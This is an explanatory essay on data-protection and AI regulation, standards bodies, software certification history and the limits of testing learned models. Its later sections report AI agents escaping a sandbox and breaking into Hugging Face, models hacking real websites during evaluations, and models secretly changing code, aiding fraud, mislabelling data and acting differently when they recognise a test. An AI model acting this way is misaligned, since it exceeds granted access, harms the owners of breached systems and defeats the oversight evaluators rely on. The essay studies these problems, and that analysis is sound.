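EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the current definition of personal data and the aim of making AI training easier, and added standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). They still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's existing rules continue to apply.

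Supporters want simpler and more predictable rules. The Commission estimated that the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Supporters can point to real uncertainty. The UK kept a near-copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Meta resumed plans to train on British users' public posts in September 2024, but it waited until May 2025 in the EU. Some businesses think the member states' version does too little. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls it a step in completely the wrong direction.

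Critics object most to the legal basis for AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the member states' version "digital expropriation" because it would generally let a company's interest in AI outweigh people's rights, including those of people who were never its customers. noyb also argues that this version would mostly help American firms, which already hold the most data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also thinks data protection would be weakened. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that a few of the Commission's provisions simplify the law, but thinks that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

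noyb's language is strong, since companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest and the European Data Protection Board has said that they may if they pass the three-part check. The change would be in who has to argue. At present the company must show that its interest outweighs the rights of the people in its data. If noyb reads the text correctly, the law would presume this, and a person who disagreed would have to object. The Commission's draft had at least promised an unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the member states' version only refers to the GDPR's existing right, which applies in specific cases. To use it, people must know that a company has their data, and they must find out before training starts, because an objection that arrives later leaves the weights unchanged.

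## Standards bodies, from quality management to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to how risky they are. Regulators can apply the GDPR as it stands, but the AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards bodies, whose committees write the rules by consensus. The committees missed two deadlines, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. International committees had already finished an AI standard, but it covers how a company manages AI and contains little about what a model should do.

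### How a committee writes a standard

The two main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. Their members are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. By the 1980s both had committees on computing whose work overlapped. In 1987 they merged these into a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which added a subcommittee on AI in 2017.

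Suppose DIN wants an international standard for testing loan models. The process goes roughly like this:

1. DIN submits a proposal. The committee's member countries vote on it, and several of them must promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. National bodies nominate its experts, whose employers usually pay for their time.
3. The committee circulates the draft and works through the countries' comments until it reaches consensus. Some members can still disagree, as long as no important group keeps opposing a major point.
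4. Each country casts one vote on the finished draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, national bodies sell copies, and the committee reviews it at least every five years.

This usually takes about three years. Companies can ignore the result unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it.

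The United States also has a government agency that writes standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made it responsible for security standards for the federal government's unclassified computers. In January 2023, it published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

### From factory quality to AI

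ISO 9001, the best-known standard in the world, also dates from 1987. Armies couldn't inspect every part they bought, so they inspected how their suppliers worked instead. A British standard of 1979 brought that idea to civilian industry, and ISO 9001 took it worldwide. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. Richard Buetow, a quality director at Motorola, joked that a company making concrete life jackets could get a certificate if it followed its documented procedures.

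The life jacket joke is a little unfair to the original scheme, because ISO 9001 was meant to supplement a product specification. A customer in 1987 normally had a contract that specified the product, and could reject life jackets that sank. The certificate added some confidence that the factory would meet the contract every time.

Computer security came next. In 1995 BSI published BS 7799, a list of good practices that British companies and the government had collected, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A second part, published in 1998, set requirements that an auditor could check, and it became the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. No customer's contract could list every attack, so the standard requires each organisation to assess its own risks and choose suitable measures, called controls. The organisation must compare its choices with a standard list and justify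 anything it leaves out.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. It has nearly the same chapters as ISO/IEC 27001 and its own list of 38 controls. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation considers what its AI systems could do to individuals and society, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 is mostly about protecting the organisation's information.

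### What an auditor checks, and what the certificate leaves out

ISO doesn't certify anyone. If the lender with the learned loan model wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, it pays a certification company, whose auditors first read the lender's documents and then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. The auditors would look for:

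- a statement of which AI systems and departments the certificate covers, which the lender decides;
- an AI policy that management has approved, and people with clear responsibility for the model;
- a risk assessment, and an impact assessment that considers applicants whom the model refuses;
- the list of controls, with reasons for any that the lender left out;
- records of where the training data came from, what tests the lender ran before release and what it did about problems;
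- internal audits, and evidence that managers read them.

Suppose the lender's procedure is to release a model only if it is at least 85% accurate. Its model scores 90%, an engineer signs the test report, and the auditor is satisfied. A rival that sets its threshold at 70% and releases a model that scores 72% can satisfy the auditor too. The auditor may question whether 70% is a sensible target, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and auditors generally don't test the model themselves. Neither certificate shows whether the applicant who earns $38,000 should have received the loan.

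Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Eighteen months later, it disclosed that its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These facts are compatible because an auditor can confirm that a company has a process for testing models and investigating incidents without knowing what the next model will do.

The certificate still has some value. The three Finnish startups whose developers had no plans for unexpected behaviour would probably have failed an audit. Management-system standards also work well for software that changes. A certificate for one version of a product loses its value when the maker retrains the model, but the lender's certificate stays valid through each refit as long as the lender follows its own procedure for updates. In 1987 somebody usually knew what a product would do, but the approach never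 depended on that knowledge, which may be why it carried over to AI so easily.

### The European method of 1985

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to agree on laws that specified the technical details of products, which could take a decade for one type of product. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach. The European Commission explains, in a reply to a complaint about AI standards, that laws since then have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards.

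The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies to write a standard. CEN and CENELEC do this together for AI. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the law's requirements, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a harmonised standard, and a product that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

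Toy safety law shows how well this can work. The law requires that toys for small children not be a choking hazard. The standard sets a test that will give every inspector the same result. A toy fails if it, or a part that comes off, fits completely inside a cylinder just under 32 millimetres wide.

The AI Act copies this method for systems it calls high-risk, including those that score people's credit. A software company that sells the loan model in the EU must give it an "appropriate" level of accuracy, check its training data for bias and make sure that people can oversee it. The company assesses its own compliance. If it follows the harmonised standards, it has "the right to presume" that its system meets the law, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). But nobody has yet built a test like the cylinder for bias or human oversight.

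ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious starting point, but Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the final Act. The European committee, JTC 21, also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this decision to "the specificities of the European context".

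JTC 21 wrote its own quality-management standard, EN 18286, for companies that sell high-risk systems. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), neither of the older standards, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, covers reporting serious incidents to the authorities or planning how to comply with the Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which data controls to apply. BSI sells audits and training, so it has an interest in companies needing another standard, but the gaps it lists are real.

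### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the bodies missed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the bodies missed that deadline too. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply a year later, on 2 August 2026.

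The governing boards of CEN and CENELEC responded with emergency measures. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the request, ETUC reported. Two weeks later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they assigned a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the six most delayed drafts and shortened the voting process. A European draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote. If the enquiry went well, a draft could now skip the formal vote, and the comments would be left for the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

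In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the companion to its data protection proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the original plan tied the start of these rules to the availability of standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, the rules would apply after six months to uses such as credit scoring and after twelve months to AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

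Small-business groups supported the link, and telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates instead. Consumer groups objected to the delay itself. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

CCIA Europe had the better idea. Under the Commission's plan, nobody could have known the start date in advance, and a company that wanted more time would have had a reason to prolong arguments in the committee that its own engineers sat on. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July. The backstop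 dates are now the actual dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union cited the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and an older product law.

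Under the EU AI Act's clause on existing systems, if the software company starts selling its loan model before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The drafters seem to have had machines in mind, since they write of individual "units" of the same type and model. It is unclear whether refitting the loan model each year counts as a significant change of design. The code and the forty inputs stay the same, but each refit might change between 100 and 1,900 decisions in every 10,000.

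### What was ready by late 2026

JTC 21's first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management. The committee's members approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. The Commission's reference to it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). JTC 21's other standards were still in development that month. The table draws on a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

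| Subject | Standard | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and harmonised |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, in public enquiry during 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |

The German enquiry on the risk-management draft ran until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). The boards will therefore miss their end-of-year target for that standard and probably for most of the others.

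EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a company to have a quality-management system. A software company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity for Article 17 only, and still has to work out for itself what an appropriate level of accuracy is. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates in claiming that the first standard "changes everything".

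General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, have no harmonised standards. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

### Why the standards were late

Part of the problem was an unrealistic deadline. The final text of the AI Act appeared in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due, while a single international standard usually takes about three years. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the process, covers this timetable and other obstacles, including the complicated relations among the participants, the cost of standards and the difficulty of turning legal requirements into measurable thresholds.

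The boards stopped unrelated projects, perhaps because they thought experts' time was scarce, since the same few hundred people tend to work on every AI standard. They also handed six drafts to a small group, which suggests they thought too many people were negotiating over the text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why some drafts were much later than others. JTC 21 adopted the proposal for the quality-management standard in 2024 and finished it in about two years. According to the law firm CMS, the drafts that needed intervention were about trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

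The difference seems to come from the subject matter. The quality-management drafters could build on nearly forty years of ISO 9001 and on ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters of a bias standard have conflicting research papers, and some of the disagreement isn't scientific. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 of the first group but only 600 of the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 1,400 people, but it approves the second group at only 75% of the first group's rate.

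If the standard requires this ratio to be at least 80%, the software company has to approve 40 people in the second group who will default, refuse 50 people in the first who would have repaid, or do some of each. If the standard instead requires the model to make mistakes equally often in both groups, the perfect model passes. Better measurement would show the drafters exactly what errors each rule causes, but it wouldn't determine which rule they should choose. Lack of agreed science is therefore a good explanation for delays on robustness, where researchers don't yet have reliable tests, but only a partial one for delays on bias.

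The committee could avoid choosing a fairness measure by telling the company to pick one and record its reasons, as ISO/IEC 42001 would. That would be quicker to agree on, but the company would then decide what the law against unfair systems requires and still get the presumption that it had complied.

### Who gets to decide

Critics think the method suits toys better than AI because of choices like this. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a report on JTC 21 in January 2025 and then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. It argued that AI standard-setting is "dominated by a few large companies" and that harmonised standards have legal effects, so the rule of law should apply to how they are made. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and committee minutes, and to make consultants disclose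 their clients.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the legal part of the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2024, it held that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, after the American activist Carl Malamud's organisation had asked the Commission for copies of some. This principle hasn't yet been applied to drafts. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management, which the public was invited to comment on.

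The Commission answered that it supervises the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can refuse to publish a reference to a bad standard, and the Parliament or a member state can object to one afterwards. But it also described standardisation as a private activity and said it may not interfere with technical content. It had earlier told the complainant that the department in charge held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for.

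CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and campaign groups, and that a task group helps them take part. Consumer and worker groups are indeed represented on the committee, and ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

Having a seat doesn't guarantee influence, though. A large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for three years, while a consumer group may have one expert for all of JTC 21. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone can comment through a national body. The emergency measures weakened that safeguard by allowing the first version to come out before the drafters had dealt with the comments. According to CMS, some of the drafters said the fast track was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

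EU safety laws have usually followed this procedure for forty years without much public concern, which is the Commission's best argument for it. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to face discrimination. Engineers have special knowledge of how wide a child's throat is, but not of whether a lender should refuse 50 reliable borrowers to bring two groups' approval rates closer together. The Parliament could have settled that kind of question in the Act, though it mostly left it open.

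On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman can recommend changes but can't order them. Publishing participants' affiliations would be easy and would let outsiders check the claim about industry dominance, though it wouldn't change who has time to attend.

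### Handing AI agents to NIST

American lawmakers also turned to a standards body after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios reported that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover verifying what agents do, evaluating their security and reliability, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Organisations would also keep a machine-readable inventory of their agents. Gottheimer complained of agents that "nobody can see them or verify who built them".

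The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal civilian agencies would apply them, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The National Bureau of Standards took a similar approach in 1977 with the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data. Only federal agencies had to use it, but banks adopted it widely, so a standard that binds the government can spread far without a general law.

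The encryption standard gave the exact output for every key and message, so anyone could check a product against it. NIST could probably specify logs and inventories almost as precisely within a year. A good log would help the payroll company in the earlier example prove whose agent had used the leaked password. Reliability is much harder to specify, because an agent that behaves well in 200 test runs may still use a stolen password in the next one, and NIST would have to decide how many failures are acceptable. The European committees have spent more than three years on such questions. Security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, support the bill, but Axios noted that other AI bills had made little headway in this Congress.

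## Certifying software against a specification

Anyone could check a product against the encryption standard of 1977. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments and standards bodies tried to check whole systems in a similar way, including computers that kept military secrets and software that shut down dangerous machines. Someone wrote a specification, the maker showed that the code met it, and an outside body certified that version. The certificate covered the product, unlike a management-system certificate, which covers how a company works. Every step of this method is hard to apply to learned models, and regulators and AI companies are still working out substitutes.

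### The Therac-25

AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. US and Canadian hospitals had 11 of the machines, according to slides by Feitelson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died.

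At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and finished the edit within eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and did not register the correction. The machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Feitelson's slides attribute the accidents to race conditions, faults in which the result depends on timing.

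The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software added one to a counter on every pass through a setup routine and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. AECL fixed this by setting the counter to a nonzero constant instead of adding to it.

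The older Therac-20 had the race condition too, but separate safety circuits blocked the beam, and the worst result was a blown fuse. AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the first safety analysis ignored the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. The analysis still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining the figure.

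One programmer had written the code for AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, with few documents saying what it should do, so a regulator had little to compare it with. Rules requiring a specification, an independent review and recorded tests would probably have caught some of the errors. But Leveson and Turner warn that coding errors like these were an unusual cause of accidents involving computers. Most came from omissions in the requirements, and certifying that code matches its requirements would not prevent those.

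### The Orange Book and its successors

Military computers needed to stop people from reading documents above their clearance. In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging whether a system could do this. The criteria became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a military standard. Evaluators examined each product and put it in one of seven classes.

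| Class | What it required |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may read their files |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", which the system enforces whatever users want |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | A security core small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly |
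| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical evidence for the design |

To reach A1, the maker had to write a mathematical model of the policy and prove that the model was consistent. It also had to write a formal specification of the design and show that the specification agreed with the model. According to the National Academies, A1 also required stricter control over changes and secure delivery to each site. The last step, matching the code to the specification, could be informal, so even the top class did not require a proof about the code. Few products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system to meet it but cancelled the product in 1990 before making any sales.

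The policy was unusually easy to specify. A user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's label, which a computer can check by comparing two stored values. The National Academies nevertheless regarded the Orange Book as an interim stage, and the vendors who used it mostly sold centralised systems. When Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, the evaluators had examined a version with no network connection.

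The Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999, merged the American scheme with European and Canadian ones. The maker lists its product's security claims, and a licensed laboratory checks them at one of seven levels. Level 1 requires only functional testing, while level 7 requires a formally verified design. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and indicates little about how much protection the product provides. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against requirements meant for systems whose users were assumed not to be hostile. A product that changes significantly needs a new evaluation.

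IEC 61508, a standard published between 1998 and 2000, did something similar for functional safety. This is safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, as when a sensor stops a metal press because a hand has entered it. Engineers estimate the danger and choose a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 to match. For a system that runs continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 less than one in 100 million.

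Nobody can determine such a rate by inspecting a program, so for software IEC 61508 mostly recommends techniques, more strongly as the level rises. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 while recognising that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. The standard's tables also marked the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level above 1.

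### What testing alone can show

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The same rule applies to hours of operation.

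| Target | Clean hours needed | Years for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: one failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| Level 2: one in a million | 3 million | 340 |
| Level 3: one in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Level 4: one in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Critical aircraft systems: one in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours often lie beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that such requirements prompted the 1993 paper, their best known. The 1993 paper also gives a simple rule: if a program has run for t hours without failing, and a tester knows nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another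 t hours without failing.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examined two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. The second was to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three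 inputs in a trillion.

The assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently did not hold when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicted, presumably because people find the same things difficult. More testing could not show that failures were independent, because Butler and Finelli calculated that if versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

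The difficulty depends on the target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one useful case, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target after 16 days of testing. For flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, certifiers had to rely on reading the code, controlling how people wrote it and proving things about the design.

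### Why the steps fail for a learned model

The lender can test its loan model on thousands of old applications in a second, but the tester also has to know the right answer for each one. When the lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The loan officers' past decisions are a poor substitute for a specification because the officers made mistakes too. For a chatbot that answers any question, nobody can even list the inputs that a specification would have to cover.

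Reading a learned model doesn't replace testing it either. AECL's engineers could find the counter involved in the Yakima accident and change it, but a learned model has weights instead of a line of code like that, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions of them.

The effects of a correction are also harder to contain in a trained model. An engineer who changes one instruction in a conventional program can often argue that the rest will behave as before, so earlier tests still provide some evidence. Refitting a model changes every weight and can reverse many decisions, so the tester should restart the test count from zero.

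The 3/n rule is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. A lender that tests its model on applications from a boom learns little about how the model will perform in a recession. Hand-written software had the same problem, but a programmer could at least see which conditions the code handled.

### Models that recognise a test

Without a specification, developers rely on evaluations. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks were too easy to measure the limit of the model's abilities, so the results gave only a lower bound. METR judged from wider evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

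Evaluations of behaviour have a further weakness, because a model may act differently if it recognises the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models into simulated workplaces in 2026 and saw some of them secretly change code, help with fraud and mislabel data. In some runs the models also showed signs of suspecting a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness than before in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document on risks and test results published with the model in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

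Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 simulated tasks and sees no sabotage. If the model treats every task as real, the upper bound on its sabotage rate is 3 in 10,000. If it recognises 9,000 of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 trials are informative and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. The laboratory can't reliably identify and discard the 9,000, because a model doesn't always write down that it suspects a test. Hand-written software occasionally had this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but investigators could find the code and the people who had ordered it.

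### Safety cases and their reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The maker chooses the argument and an assessor looks for flaws in it. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits learned models better than a checklist of coding techniques does, because it can use any kind of evidence. But it also makes a persuasive document about an unsafe system easier to write. An RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, had a safety case that the official inquiry found to be full of errors.

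AI companies have begun to write similar documents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's longer *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It breaks down the risk from misaligned models (those that act against what their developers want) into the chance of each kind of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

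Much of this argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is right, the absence of evidence of sabotage is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that the claim may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

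In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the claim for now but is less sure that Anthropic would notice a problem. Models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incidents. This is a strong objection because the argument assumes that monitoring will usually catch a misbehaving model at least once.

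METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

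The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. The company will then need good evidence about alignment or safeguards, which the reviewers thought it lacked.

The reviewers also had much less power than the Orange Book's evaluators, who worked for the government and could refuse a rating. The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it redacted nothing.

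METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of this.

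Review has still had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. The Orange Book's evaluators had a written policy to check a product against, and AI companies would have to publish something comparable before an audit could mean as much.

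### A certified limit around the model

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the learned model away from the final safety decision. ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those they can cover with extra measures, and those for which nobody yet knows adequate measures. It also considers how much the safety of the whole system depends on the AI. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

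A factory robot might use a camera and a learned model to slow down when a person comes near. The factory could also install a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the robot's power when anything crosses it. The curtain is simple enough to certify under IEC 61508, so the camera model can make mistakes without anyone getting hurt. The Therac-20's safety circuits protected patients from faulty software in the same way. However, the curtain also stops the robot when a stray cardboard box crosses the beams.

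This works where a simple device can detect danger and where stopping is safe. Neither is true of the loan model, and stopping it would mean refusing everyone, which also does harm. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that protects only if the agent can't get out. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs and reached Hugging Face.

### Approving the changes in advance

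The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt most directly with models that change. A maker normally needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which could mean a new application for each retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The maker submits the device with a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

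For example, a clinic might use software that identifies diabetic patients with retinal disease from photographs of their eyes. The cleared version finds 445 of 500 patients with the disease, or 89%. The maker wants to retrain it every year and add a second camera. The maker's plan requires tests on images not used for training to show, with 95% confidence, that a new version finds at least 85% of diseased patients on each camera. It also requires that false alarms not rise.

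The first retrained version finds 455 of the 500, or 91%. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably at least 88%, and the maker can release the version without asking the FDA again. On the new camera, the version finds 82 of 100. The true rate could be from about 75% to 90%, so the maker can't add the camera yet. If the maker also wanted to detect glaucoma, it would need a new application, because the plan covers only the original use.

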